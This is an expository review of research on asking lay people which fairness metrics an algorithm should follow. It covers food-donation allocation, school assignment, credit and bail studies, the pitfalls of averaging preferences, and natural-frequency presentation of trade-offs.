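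The individual models seem to have been good. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) reports that many people answered up to 100 comparisons, and that their models predicted such choices with roughly 90% accuracy. When Lee and colleagues tested the combined algorithm on past donations, it distributed food more equitably than the human dispatchers had, without making deliveries less efficient. Participants felt that their models represented their beliefs and thought the final algorithm was fair. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in how staff made decisions.

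These are among the best results for simplified elicitation, but a test on past donations can't show whether volunteers would accept the new routes. The participants had volunteered for a long process, and all but one were white. The pantries' clients didn't take part, and the researchers relied on pantry staff to represent them.

Recent work has mostly been about how to combine people's views after eliciting them. Suppose 60% of the models always prefer the nearer of two pantries and 40% always prefer the needier one. The Borda rule would send every donation to the nearer pantry, so the minority would never get its way. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026), which draws on the WeBuildAI project, proposes a ranking rule meant to make a series of decisions proportional. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests that AI models contributed by different people could vote in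 the same way, but the study ran its systems centrally and didn't try this.

*Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) applies similar ideas to public budgets. Residents review 30 proposed projects at home, vote individually and decide together how much weight shared values should have compared with individual votes. An algorithm then spends a virtual budget on behalf of each person and each value, and everybody receives a receipt showing where their budget went. A bank could adapt the receipt to show people how their answers affected its choice of model.

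### The case for simpler questions

The philosophical argument is that people recognise unfair cases more easily than they state principles. Jung and colleagues illustrate it with the 2018 US Open final, in which an umpire penalised Serena Williams for what she said to him. James Blake, another player, tweeted that he had said worse without being penalised. Blake didn't need a general theory of umpiring to see that two similar cases had been treated differently. His judgment might also reflect a view of fairness that no standard formula captures, in which case asking him to choose from a list of metrics would not reveal it.

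This seems right about individual cases but less convincing about groups, because comparing one pair of applicants can't show that a bank approves 56% of one group and 38% of another. People's judgments about cases can also conflict with principles they hold on reflection. *WeBuildAI* deals with this by letting people move between comparisons and explicit rules until the two agree, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium.

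Simple questions also require less teaching. The students in Jung and colleagues' study read a description of the data and the task, then judged pairs of defendants without learning what a false positive rate was. People comparing two models have to be able to read a chart of errors, which takes more learning, but they don't need to know the names of the metrics or how they conflict. This is a big advantage when a researcher has only a few minutes, because people did badly on tests after short explanations of the metrics.

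Another advantage of comparing two achievable models is that it forces people to face a trade-off. Participants in Luo and colleagues' credit study could demand a gap of no more than 5% without giving anything up. In the seven-question search, every reduction in wrongful refusals brings more wrongful approvals, so a person's answers show how much of one error they would accept to avoid the other.

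Finally, simpler questions can reach more people, because thousands can answer the same comparisons on a web page without the long interviews that Luo and colleagues needed. The fairness studies described here mostly haven't used this advantage. They were small, with 43 students, ten people judging cancer tests and 23 people in the food project. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, by contrast, drew on millions of answers from the Moral Machine, a website about dilemmas for self-driving cars. But it acknowledges that people answering online may know little about the issue or spend too little time on it.

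A large sample can still leave people out. *Whose?*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, explains that algorithms that pick the most informative person to ask next can neglect minorities. It recommends dividing the population into groups and setting a minimum number of respondents from each. This requires a few more questions, but a bank that wants to know what refused applicants think needs to hear from enough of them.

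## How can simplified elicitation distort people's views?

Survey questions are often simple because a researcher has already made the difficult decisions, such as which options to offer and how to turn the answers into a metric. Respondents usually can't see those decisions, so a bank can survey many refused applicants and still misunderstand what they want.

### Options that leave out what people want

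Under a system that began in 2011, San Francisco families could rank as many of the city's 72 public elementary schools as they liked, and an algorithm matched children to places to satisfy the rankings as efficiently as possible. By 2018 the school board had voted to redesign the system, because many families disliked it and the schools were still segregated by race and income.

For *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, Robertson and Salehi (2020) interviewed parents and studied a school district's policy documents. Some of what families wanted couldn't be expressed by ranking schools. A council of African American parents called for good programmes in poorer neighbourhoods, so children wouldn't have to leave their communities to get a decent education. Some parents without cars needed school buses. They could rank a distant school low, but the district couldn't tell from this that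 they liked the school and had no way of getting there.

The rankings could even make a failure look like a success. The district gave priority to children from the neighbourhoods with the lowest-performing schools, and most of these children got their first choice. Yet many still enrolled in under-served schools. Robertson and Salehi argue that the schools would have stayed heavily segregated even if every child had got their first choice.

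Parents ranking schools were choosing for their own child, not judging which system would be fair to everyone, but the same distortion can occur when a researcher asks about loans. Suppose both models use telephone registration. Someone who objects to this, as many participants in Luo and colleagues' credit study did, still has to pick a model, and the researcher then records the choice as a preference about approval rates.

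The obvious remedy is to let people help set the options. Robertson and Salehi suggest that families could weight factors such as distance and language programmes, comment on who should get priority, and discuss which factors belong on the form. They also accept that collecting preferences can work well where people have roughly equal power, and cite the food donation project WeBuildAI. But in that project, Lee and colleagues left out each recipient's address and whether it was a shelter or a food pantry, because these details might reveal clients' race, gender or age and invite prejudice. This was probably sensible, but it meant that no participant's model could give shelters priority.

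Few projects give people much influence over the options. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 80 research papers that described involving stakeholders in designing AI systems. Stakeholders could influence technical choices, such as the model's features or objective, in only eight of them. They couldn't decide against using AI in any, which isn't surprising because the review covered only projects that were designing AI systems. Adding a "neither" option and a space for reasons would at least let researchers see that something is missing.

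### Answers that fit several metrics

Even when the options include what a person wants, their answers may not reveal it. Suppose a researcher compares the original loan model, M, with two others that treat Group A identically. In Group B, Model N approves 18 people who would repay and 7 who would not. Model P approves 28 of each. The table shows the gap between the two groups, in percentage points.

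| Metric | M | N | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 18 | 31 | 0 |
| Equal opportunity | 0 | 20 | 13 |
| Predictive equality | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Predictive parity | 23 | 14 | 36 |

If someone calls M fairer than N, their answer fits demographic parity, equal opportunity and predictive equality, because M has the smaller gap on all three. Assuming the person follows one of these metrics or predictive parity, and hasn't made a mistake, the answer rules out only predictive parity. If they also call M fairer than P, this rules out demographic parity, but equal opportunity and predictive equality remain possible. A researcher who set out to test for equal opportunity could easily report that the person supports it.

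A third question would separate the two. Suppose Model Q approves 24 people in Group B who would repay and 21 who would not, while Model R approves 21 and 14. Q satisfies equal opportunity but has a 10-point gap on predictive equality, and R does the reverse. A person who wants equalized odds would have to say which gap is worse.

The answers about M, N and P also fit someone who doesn't compare the groups at all. Take the person from the seven-question search, who gives a weight of 0.70 to each wrongful refusal and 0.30 to each wrongful approval. The three models make the same errors in Group A, so only the errors in Group B matter:

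- M: 0.70 × 6 + 0.30 × 14 = 8.4
- N: 0.70 × 12 + 0.30 × 7 = 10.5
- P: 0.70 × 2 + 0.30 × 28 = 9.8

This person prefers M to both rivals because its weighted error total is the lowest. Anyone whose weight on wrongful refusals is between about 0.54 and 0.78 would make the same choice. The researcher could test whether this person cares about the groups by asking them to choose between M and a model that makes the same total number of each error but refuses 6 payers in Group A and 12 in Group B, whereas M refuses 12 and 6. Someone who only counts errors would have no preference, while someone who cares about equal opportunity would prefer M.

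Hiranandani and colleagues' method separates the two concerns more systematically by first showing people models that treat the groups identically. This works well, but it needs many more questions and can only separate explanations the researcher has thought of. Someone might choose M just because 38 approvals looks like a reasonable compromise between N's 25 and P's 56. The easiest way to find this out is to ask them why they chose it.

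### Views that change along the way

Most methods for inferring weights assume that a person's weights stay the same throughout, but one of the 12 researchers and practitioners whom Delgado and colleagues interviewed had seen people's priorities change. This person had worked on a system for allocating resources, in which stakeholders trained models by comparing pairs of options. Many stakeholders finished with very different priorities from those they had started with, and the interviewee compared modelling their values to "trying to hit a moving target". For example, someone might begin by wanting resources nearby, then start to wonder during the comparisons whether poverty and income should count too.

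If a person changes their mind while answering, a program that fits one set of weights to all their answers will mix their old and new views. A person who prioritizes distance in 20 comparisons and poverty in the next 20 could end up with a model that weights the two factors about equally, a view they never held.

People also give different answers to the same question without any clear change of mind. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, and repeated six of the cases in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, which analyzed answers from 52 people, participants departed from their usual answer at most 1% of the time on easy cases, but 12% to 14% of the time on hard ones. If someone gives their usual answer 86% of the time, two independent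 answers to the same question will differ about 24% of the time. Only five people were consistent on all six cases.

Rushing doesn't seem to explain this, because people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice. Answers to hard cases were less stable when the two patients scored nearly the same on the weights estimated for that person. This fits Hiranandani and colleagues' assumption that people make mistakes mostly when two options are close in value. The error rates may not carry over to choices between loan models, though, because choosing between patients is a different task.

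Real changes of view are harder to deal with. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) followed 404 people through three to five sessions of similar kidney decisions and fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. A person's models tended to agree less when the sessions were further apart, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). Many people relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, which would make their earlier answers better evidence of their values, or they may have worked out what mattered, which would favor the later answers. Keswani and colleagues point out that participants' choices alone can't show which explanation is right.

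People form views partly by thinking about cases, so not every change in their views is a distortion. In WeBuildAI, one volunteer sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, then decided while writing an explicit rule that size shouldn't matter. Lee and colleagues let people retrain their models after this exercise, and 13 participants did so by answering another 50 to 100 comparisons.

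The bigger danger is that researchers stop asking too early. Of the 68 projects in Delgado and colleagues' review that elicited preferences or values, 57 engaged with stakeholders only once. A bank could repeat a few early questions at the end of a survey and ask people about any answers that changed. It should also repeat the survey in later years, because a model of someone's preferences can go out of date while it is still used to vote on their behalf.

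### Views that the answers can't express

Simplified elicitation can leave people with no way to express a view, even when the view is stable and they answer every question carefully. *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, by Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe, examines this problem in the division of resources. The standard method is to ask each person how much they value each item, then choose the division with the highest total value. People can then say how much they want something for themselves, but not that they mind others going without.

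Shirali and colleagues add two numbers for each person, α and β, taken from a standard model in behavioural economics:

value = own benefit − α × (how far others are ahead) − β × (how far others are behind)

How far others are ahead is the total amount by which better-off people's benefits exceed this person's, divided by the number of other people. The last term is calculated the same way for people who are worse off. Someone whose α and β are both zero cares only about their own benefit.

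Suppose a charity is dividing a food delivery between two pantries. The first would get 10 units of benefit from the whole delivery and the second would get 8, with proportionally less for part of it. The standard method gives everything to the first pantry. But if both pantry managers dislike inequality, with α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, equalising the benefits would be better by the managers' own standards.

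| | Everything to the first pantry | Equal benefits |
|---|---|---|
| First pantry's share of the food | 100% | 44% |
| First pantry's benefit | 10 | 4.4 |
| Second pantry's benefit | 0 | 4.4 |
| Total benefit | 10 | 8.9 |
| Total value, counting inequality | 7 | 8.9 |

The charity gives up 11% of the total benefit, and the total value rises from 7 to 8.9. Shirali and colleagues prove that the share of total benefit lost can grow at most in proportion to people's dislike of inequality, regardless of the number of people. But one person can lose a much larger share. The first pantry loses more than half its benefit here, and the worst individual loss can grow with the number of people.

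This theoretical result leaves open how to find each person's α and β, which few people could state directly. A researcher could estimate them by asking people to compare divisions like the two in the table. This would still be simplified elicitation, but the formula would account for concern about others. It couldn't represent other objections, such as that the charity shouldn't consider a pantry's location.

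Formulas can also misrepresent how people combine features. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025), 20 members of the public explained their decisions about who should get a kidney. Half used thresholds or other nonlinear rules. For example, a person might think it matters whether a patient has any children, but not how many. A model that multiplies the number of children by a weight can't represent this, because it makes the difference between one child and three count twice as much as the difference between none and one.

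More flexible models can represent such rules, but they generally need more data. Lee and colleagues tried neural networks and decision trees for the food project, but a simple linear model predicted people's answers best, perhaps because each person had made only dozens of comparisons. Some participants still disagreed with what the linear models had learned, for example that an organisation's priority should rise steadily with its size.

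### Averages that shortchange minorities

Suppose a researcher has inferred everyone's weights correctly and needs a single policy. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* proposed averaging the weights. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) shows that, although averaging counts everyone equally, a minority can get its preferred outcome in a smaller share of cases than its share of the population.

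Suppose 70% of the people in a food project care only about choosing the closer pantry and 30% care only about choosing the needier one. Averaging their preferences gives a weight of 0.7 to closeness and 0.3 to need. When one pantry is closer and the other is needier, the needier one wins only if its advantage in need is more than about 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) the other's advantage in closeness. If the differences in closeness and need are equally likely to point in any direction, the needier pantry wins in 26% of these cases, although 30% of the people would choose it every time.

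The shortfall gets worse as the groups' views move further apart. Feffer and colleagues treat each group's weights as an arrow of length 1. If the angle between the arrows is θ, the groups disagree about θ/180° of all choices. The averaged arrow lies between them, at an angle φ from the majority's arrow, where

tan φ = a sin θ / [(1 − a) + a cos θ]

and a is the minority's share of the population. The minority wins φ/θ of the disputed choices. For a minority of 30%, the results are:

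| Angle between the groups | Choices in dispute | Disputed choices the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |

So far everyone has answered honestly, but a majority that knows how averaging works can do better by exaggerating. In the food example, the 70% could report a weight of 0.90 on closeness and −0.43 on need, as though they wanted food to go to the *less* needy pantry. The negative weight exactly cancels the minority's answers, so the average puts no weight on need. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always do this. If the groups reach a stable outcome, in which neither could gain by changing its answers, the majority wins every dispute.

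Real groups aren't this uniform, and people answering a survey may not know enough about everyone else to exaggerate effectively. But the first problem doesn't depend on anyone exaggerating, and other voting rules have their own drawbacks. Taking the median weight for each feature removes the incentive to lie, but the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Picking one person at random and following their weights also removes that incentive, and it gives the minority exactly its share in expectation, but few people would want a bank's lending policy chosen by lottery.

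Feffer and colleagues conclude that a better voting rule won't reconcile conflicting values on its own, and that people may also need ways to debate those values. *From Preference Elicitation to Participatory ML* (Feffer, Skirpan and colleagues, 2023) also cautions against treating structured preference questions as equivalent to participatory design. It proposes ten dimensions for evaluating the participation of people without technical training.

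Keeping the disagreement visible also helps. WeBuildAI does this by showing dispatchers each stakeholder group's ranking. One volunteer lost some trust in the organisation when she saw that its staff put little weight on poverty and access to food, but she was glad that the staff would see the difference too. The project's participants also helped decide how much each group's vote should count. Averaging their suggestions gave 46% to the organisation's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. With three staff members and eight people from recipient organisations, each staff member's model had about five times the voting power of that of each person from a recipient organisation. Participants favoured staff because they thought staff knew the whole operation best. Because the weights are explicit, others can dispute them.

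### Direct explanation has mediators too

Simplified elicitation and direct explanation both rely on someone else to mediate between people and the metrics. Luo and colleagues raise this as an objection to simplified elicitation, but in their own longer credit study, they chose which metrics to offer, how to describe them and the order of the steps.

The people who explain the technology to participants can also have a lot of influence. Delgado and colleagues found that many projects rely on user experience specialists to give these explanations to participants and pass on their views. One interviewee who worked on the algorithm "hardly got to talk to them at all". Delgado and colleagues warn that such go-betweens may amplify some voices and leave out others. Lupetti, Zaga and Cila also warn that participatory design can reinforce power imbalances even when everyone means well. Stanford's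 *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* argues that every technical choice in learning from preferences is also a choice about fairness, which researchers can make consciously but cannot avoid.

Both approaches involve a mediator, so it matters more whether people can see and contest what the mediator has done. WeBuildAI did well on this. Lee and colleagues showed each participant graphs of two models, one inferred from the participant's comparisons and one based on rules the participant had written, without saying which was which. They also went through every test case where the models disagreed with each other or with the participant's answer. Of the 15 people who chose between the models, ten picked the inferred one and five picked the one based on their rules.

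One of those five ran a shelter and food pantry. The inferred model matched 90% of his answers, while his own rules matched 76%. He still trusted the rules more because he thought policy should follow from principles rather than case-by-case decisions. A researcher who automatically chose the more accurate model would have overruled him.

People may be unable to contest a formula even when they see it, as the confusion over the length of P7's "short" loans suggests. But they can contest an inference about their views without seeing a formula. Suppose a bank interprets someone's preference for M as support for predictive equality. The bank could tell them that this implies choosing Model R over Model Q, and so refusing three more people in Group B who would repay in order to refuse seven more who would not. If the person objects, the bank has probably inferred the wrong metric.

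## Does the method of asking change the answer?

In two credit studies by Luo and colleagues, none of the 44 participants chose demographic parity as their preferred metric. Yet when another team inferred people's preferences from simple comparisons, demographic parity matched about three-quarters of them. The method of asking may not explain this difference, because the studies also differed in whom they asked, what the decisions were about and which metrics they offered. Other surveys have found different metrics to be the most popular.

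### Four surveys with different winners

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, reported the result in favour of demographic parity. They recruited 200 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Half judged predictions about which defendants would reoffend, and the rest judged predictions about skin cancer.

Each test showed ten invented people, their actual outcomes, and the predictions of two algorithms that were equally accurate overall. The participant picked the more discriminatory algorithm and explained why. After up to 20 tests, a program estimated which of four metrics the participant was following: demographic parity, equal error rates overall, equal false negative rates, or equal false discovery rates (the share of mistakes among people the algorithm labels high-risk).

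The program works like the search that gives every possible weight a probability. It treats the four metrics as equally likely at first and updates their probabilities after each answer. In simulations, it identified a person's metric in about 20 tests when it chose the most informative test each time, compared with at least 600 when tests were chosen at random.

Demographic parity was a confident match for 80% of participants in the crime scenario and 73% in the cancer scenario. No other metric matched more than 4%. Srivastava and colleagues had instead predicted that people would care about false positives and false negatives in criminal justice and about accuracy in medicine. Random clicking doesn't seem to explain the result, because simulated random answers didn't favour demographic parity much.

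Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning*, recruited 502 people from the same website and got a different result. Each participant compared two models for deciding which defendants get bail, using bar charts that showed how each model treated black and white defendants. One model equalised one property and let another vary, and the other model did the reverse. The four properties were accuracy, the chance of getting bail, the rate of mistaken refusals, and whether the model ignored race.

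Asked to choose between equal rates of mistaken refusal and equal accuracy, 54% of participants preferred equal mistaken refusals and 15% preferred equal accuracy when the unequal rates disadvantaged white defendants. When the unequal rates disadvantaged black defendants, the figures were 57% and 18%. The rest were unsure in both cases. Participants also preferred equal mistaken refusals to demographic parity, by 47% to 16%, when white defendants were disadvantaged, but showed no significant preference when black defendants were.

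Harrison and colleagues call a mistaken refusal of bail a false positive, because the model has wrongly predicted that the defendant won't turn up for trial. But bail is the favourable decision, so equalising the rate of these refusals across groups, among defendants who would have turned up, is the same as equal opportunity.

In *Human perceptions of fairness*, Sengewald, Schlichter and colleagues (2023) surveyed 258 people about an algorithm that decides whom to invite to job interviews. These respondents, too, judged demographic parity less fair than equal opportunity and equalized odds, which take account of whether applicants are eligible.

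In *Balancing Act*, Alkhathlan, Cachel and colleagues (2024) tested metrics for rankings. They showed rankings of eight students from two groups to 480 people in the United States, 40 for each of the study's 12 versions. The top student got a scholarship of $8,000, and each student below got $1,000 less than the one above. Participants rated the fairness of each ranking from 1 to 6.

The study used two metrics, both forms of demographic parity. NDKL measures whether each group has its proportional share of the top place, the top two places, the top three and so on, with more weight on the highest places. ARP measures whether each group ranks higher equally often across all pairs of students from different groups.

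Participants cared most about grades, which neither metric measures. When the groups had four students each, they favoured a ranking in grade order even if it put one entire group above the other, which gives the worst possible score on both metrics.

Alkhathlan and colleagues also report that people preferred NDKL to ARP, but grades probably explain this preference too. When one group had six students and the other had two, people preferred NDKL in 40 of 64 comparisons. But one of the two rankings that represented NDKL was in grade order. It scored 0.37 on NDKL, where 0 is perfectly fair, while the rankings that represented ARP scored 0.20. Anyone who preferred the grade-order ranking to those chose a ranking that both metrics rate as less fair.

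### Why the results are hard to compare

| Study | Year | Decision | Participants | How they gave their views | Metrics on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | 2019 | Crime and cancer predictions | 200 online workers | Picked the more discriminatory algorithm | Demographic parity and three error metrics |
| Harrison and colleagues | 2020 | Bail | 502 online workers | Chose between two charted models | Two of four properties |
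| Sengewald and colleagues | 2023 | Job interviews | 258 survey participants | Judged fairness | Demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds |
| Alkhathlan and colleagues | 2024 | Scholarships | 480 online participants | Rated rankings | Two ranking metrics |
| Luo and colleagues | 2026 | Credit | 26 people, in person | Matched metrics to features | Eight metrics, plus their own |

The studies offered participants different metrics, and these differences matter a lot. The main experiment by Srivastava and colleagues left out equal false positive rates, the property that did best in the bail study. Another version included it but left out demographic parity, so neither version tested the two against each other. In that second version, the program couldn't confidently match most participants to any metric. In the credit study, by contrast, people who liked equal approval rates but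 worried about qualifications could choose conditional statistical parity, and ten did.

People may also prefer a criterion that isn't a group metric, and a survey that offers only group metrics can't detect that preference. *Perceptions of algorithmic criteria* (2024) reports that people rated hiring algorithms as fairer when the algorithms were explicitly blind to characteristics such as age, gender and race than when they had no stated fairness criterion.

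The type of decision probably matters too. In *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders* (2024), people in China, France, Japan and the United States chose metrics in three scenarios. The share who chose the same metric every time ranged from 30% in the United States to 40% in Japan, so most people's choices changed even though the questionnaire was the same. Some might have changed their answer even if they had seen the same scenario twice, so these figures don't show how much the scenario mattered.

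Harrison and colleagues suggest that the way researchers display the models could explain the disagreement over demographic parity. With ten pictured people, anyone can check demographic parity by counting the high-risk labels in each group. To compare false negative rates, they have to find the people who did reoffend, count how many the algorithm missed in each group, turn the counts into rates and repeat this for the other algorithm. One person can also change these rates a lot, because if the ten people include all four combinations of two races and two genders, at least one combination has no more than two people.

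Srivastava and colleagues partly tested this with an interface that calculated all four metrics for the participant. Demographic parity matched the choices of 17 of 20 people in the crime scenario and nine of 20 in the cancer scenario. Nine of 20 is not a majority, although they say that demographic parity still captured the majority's choices in both scenarios. The drop from 73% to 45% in the cancer scenario suggests that easier access to the other metrics can change people's answers, though 20 people is too few to be sure.

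The studies also worded their questions differently. Srivastava and colleagues asked which algorithm was more discriminatory, which isn't quite the same as asking which is less fair. Harrison and colleagues asked about bias and fairness separately, and 39% of their participants rated at least one model as no more than somewhat biased but also no more than somewhat fair. One participant objected that a model made too many mistakes, even though it made them equally often for both races. Someone could therefore think that unequal approval rates are the clearest sign of discrimination and still believe that a fair model needs equal opportunity.

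The bail survey also had wording problems. "Mistakenly denied bail" describes an injustice, while "accuracy" sounds technical, which may have helped equal mistaken refusals win. The survey gave the percentage of defendants mistakenly denied bail without saying whether this was a percentage of all defendants or only of those who would have turned up. Equal opportunity means equalizing the second percentage, so some people may have endorsed a slightly different metric from the one the researchers intended.

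People's answers can also depend on who benefits. In one version of the scholarship study, 92% of participants rated a ranking by grades positively when black students were at the top, but only 70% did when white students were. The credit study didn't ask about race, so its participants may have been thinking about different injustices.

Education is a less convincing explanation. Most of the people in the credit study had degrees, but in the crime scenario demographic parity matched the choices of similar shares of graduates (79%) and non-graduates (77%). People had far more experience of AI in 2026 than in 2019, but whether this changed their answers is unknown because none of the later studies repeated the original test.

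So the method of asking could account for much of the disagreement, but so could several other things. Researchers have to assign the method at random to isolate its effect.

### A randomised test in Zurich

Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026) came closest to doing this. All 109 of their technically trained participants considered the same decision. An employment agency uses a model to choose which job seekers get coaching, and the model favours white job seekers over black ones. Participants had to pick the best of four quantities to compare between the two groups:

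- accuracy, the share of job seekers about whom the model is right;
- statistical parity, the share who get a place (another name for demographic parity);
- equal opportunity, the share who get a place among those who would find a job after coaching;
- true-positive comparison, the share of all job seekers who get a place and then find a job.

A random half of the participants (54 people) chose directly from descriptions of the four metrics. The other 55 answered two guided questions. One was about who benefits from the agency's decisions. The other was about desert, meaning whether to compare the average benefit across all job seekers or only across those who would find a job. Each pair of answers led to a metric.

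| Who benefits? | Compare all job seekers | Compare only those who would find a job |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who gets a place | Statistical parity | Equal opportunity |
| Those who get a place and find a job | True-positive comparison | Equal opportunity |
| Those about whom the model is right | Accuracy | Equal opportunity |

The right-hand column is mathematically correct. Among people who would find a job, exactly those who get a place benefit under each of the three answers about benefit. But as a result, three of the six routes through the questions end at equal opportunity.

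Kandul and colleagues published the combined metric choices of all participants and enough detail about the guided group to work out its choices. Subtracting the guided group's choices from the combined total gives the unguided group's choices.

| Metric | Unguided choices | Guided choices | Guided choices expected from random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 19 | 6 | 9.2 |
| Statistical parity | 14 | 8 | 9.2 |
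| Equal opportunity | 17 | 31 | 27.5 |
| True-positive comparison | 4 | 10 | 9.2 |
| Total | 54 | 55 | 55 |

The format changed people's choices. The share choosing equal opportunity rose from 31% to 56%, and the share choosing accuracy fell from 35% to 11%. If the format had no effect, a difference this large between the two groups would arise only about twice in a thousand experiments.

Kandul and colleagues go further and argue that the guided questions help lay people make "more informed decisions". The data don't support this. If everyone had answered both questions at random, about 50% would have ended up with equal opportunity, and the actual pattern of choices doesn't differ significantly from the random one (p = 0.64).

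This doesn't prove that people answered at random, because, as Kandul and colleagues point out, a group divided evenly between firm opposing views would produce the same pattern. With only 55 people, the test could also miss a moderate preference. But the popularity of equal opportunity isn't evidence of better understanding if people who understood nothing would have made it just as popular. That popularity also depends partly on how the researchers divided up the answers. If the question about desert had offered a third option, such as comparing only people who would not find a job, random answers would have led to equal opportunity a third of the time instead of half.

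The guided format also differed from the unguided one in ways unrelated to reflection. Once participants had answered the question about benefit, they saw only two of the four metrics. Someone who thought that everyone with a place benefits could no longer choose accuracy, the most popular option in the unguided group. The instructions also gave a reason for counting only people who would find a job (the agency shouldn't waste money on coaching that fails), but no comparable reason for counting everyone. Participants may have found this argument convincing on reflection, or they may just have followed the hint.

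Kandul and colleagues mostly emphasize the true-positive comparison, which they think best reflects the average benefit to each group. They report that guidance made people significantly more likely to choose it (z = 3.28). But an increase from four of 54 people to ten of 55 gives a z-score of about 1.7, below the usual cut-off of 1.96 for significance. The evidence for the shift towards equal opportunity is much stronger.

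The researchers did not show that guidance made people better informed, because they did not measure how informed people were. They did not test afterwards whether the guided group could better predict what their metric would require, or show participants the metrics they had rejected and ask whether they wanted to switch.

Guided and unguided participants rated the agency's allocation as about equally fair after choosing a metric and calculating the gap between the groups. People's judgments about actual decisions may therefore be more stable than their choice of metric. If so, it would be risky for a bank to treat someone's chosen metric as a precise statement of their values.

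### What a decisive experiment would look like

Both groups in the Zurich experiment saw metrics, so it didn't compare explaining metrics directly with inferring a metric from people's judgments about models. A better experiment would randomly assign people from one population to these two methods, using the same loan decisions and metrics for both.

1. One group would learn about the metrics and choose one. The other would compare pairs of loan models without seeing any metric, and a program would infer one from their answers.
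2. Everyone would then take the same comprehension test, which would ask what the bank must do to satisfy each metric. The test has to come after the main task because its questions could teach the second group about the metrics.
3. Each person would see what their chosen or inferred metric means for applicants, alongside the effects of a rival metric. They could endorse it, reject it or say that neither is acceptable.

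The endorsement step needs a comparison group, because people often agree with whatever a researcher shows them. Some participants should see the effects of a metric picked at random. If 70% of people endorse the inferred metric and 65% endorse the random one, the inference has added very little.

The researchers also need to know how often people change their minds when the method stays the same. They could bring everyone back a week later and have half repeat their first method and half switch to the other. If 25% of those who repeat a method end up with a different metric, compared with 40% of those who switch, the method accounts for only 15 percentage points of the change.

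Before collecting data, the researchers should calculate what results random answers would produce under each method. Srivastava and colleagues did this by simulation, and the Zurich results are hard to interpret without such a calculation. The experiment would also have to be fairly large. If 30% of people choose demographic parity under one method and 50% under the other, the researchers would need about 93 people per method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For a difference of 35% against 45%, they would need about 375 per method.

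The comprehension scores would help explain any difference between the two methods' results. If the results differ only among people who scored badly, misunderstanding is a likely cause, and the researchers could check by giving a random half of the participants more teaching. If the results differ even among people who scored well, and both groups endorse their own results, many people are probably willing to accept several metrics. A bank would then have no good reason to treat either answer as the true one.

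None of the five studies in the table does all of this, nor does the Zurich experiment, but parts of it have been done elsewhere. In *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023), each participant answered two sets of comparison questions about which COVID-19 patients should have priority, with each set chosen by a different procedure. Participants then picked between the two resulting recommendations without having to judge the procedures themselves. Both procedures were forms of simplified elicitation, but the same final step would work for comparing an inferred metric with one that people choose directly.

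This check is more demanding than testing whether an inferred metric predicts people's answers. The weights inferred in the cancer-diagnosis trial, which *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (2020) also reports, passed that test for most people. But a person can make predictable choices and still object to the rule that predicts them, as the shelter manager in the food donation project did.

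The experiment could also make participants' pay depend on their choices. *Fairness Preferences, Actual and Hypothetical* (Peng, Naecker and colleagues, 2020) describes a design in which online workers vote on how to share out bonuses. The vote is hypothetical for half of the workers and determines what the other half are paid. A fairness study could similarly use a model to decide which participants get a bonus, and choose that model according to the metric they prefer.

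## Which presentations make the trade-offs clearer?

Researchers have options between showing people formulas and hiding the metrics completely. They can replace percentages with counts of people, label errors in plain words, let people adjust a model and watch the results, or bring in experts to explain.

The best way to judge these methods is to test what people understand, because their opinions of a presentation can be misleading. In an experiment in *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests*, almost nobody could work out what the test results meant from percentages, while almost 30% could from counts. Yet people rated the two versions as about equally useful.

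### Counts instead of percentages

Psychologists call these counts natural frequencies. In the 1990s, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage showed that they help people with problems such as working out how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have breast cancer. Predictive parity requires the same calculation. Suppose a bank describes how the original loan model treats Group B in two ways:

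- In percentages, 30% of applicants would repay. The model approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not. What share of the approved applicants would repay?
- In counts, 30 of 100 applicants would repay and 70 would not. The model approves 24 of the 30 and 14 of the 70. How many of the approved applicants would repay?

With percentages, a person has to calculate (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) to get 63%. With counts, they only have to add 24 and 14 to get the same answer, 24 out of 38.

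The bank could simply print the 63%, but counts let people see where it comes from. Approved applicants in Group B are less likely to repay than those in Group A, even though the model approves 80% of payers and 20% of non-payers in both groups. This is because Group B has 70 non-payers and Group A has only 40, so the approved 20% of non-payers make up a much larger share of Group B's approvals.

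Counts help a lot, but most people still get these problems wrong. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, cite a meta-analysis in which about 4% of people answered correctly with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. A tree diagram, which splits everyone into groups and then splits each group again, can add to the improvement. *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning* reports these shares of correct answers:

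| | Text only | Tree diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 6% | 22% |
| Natural frequencies | 42% | 60% |

People given the frequency tree also answered faster, in a median of about three minutes compared with more than four and a half for either text.

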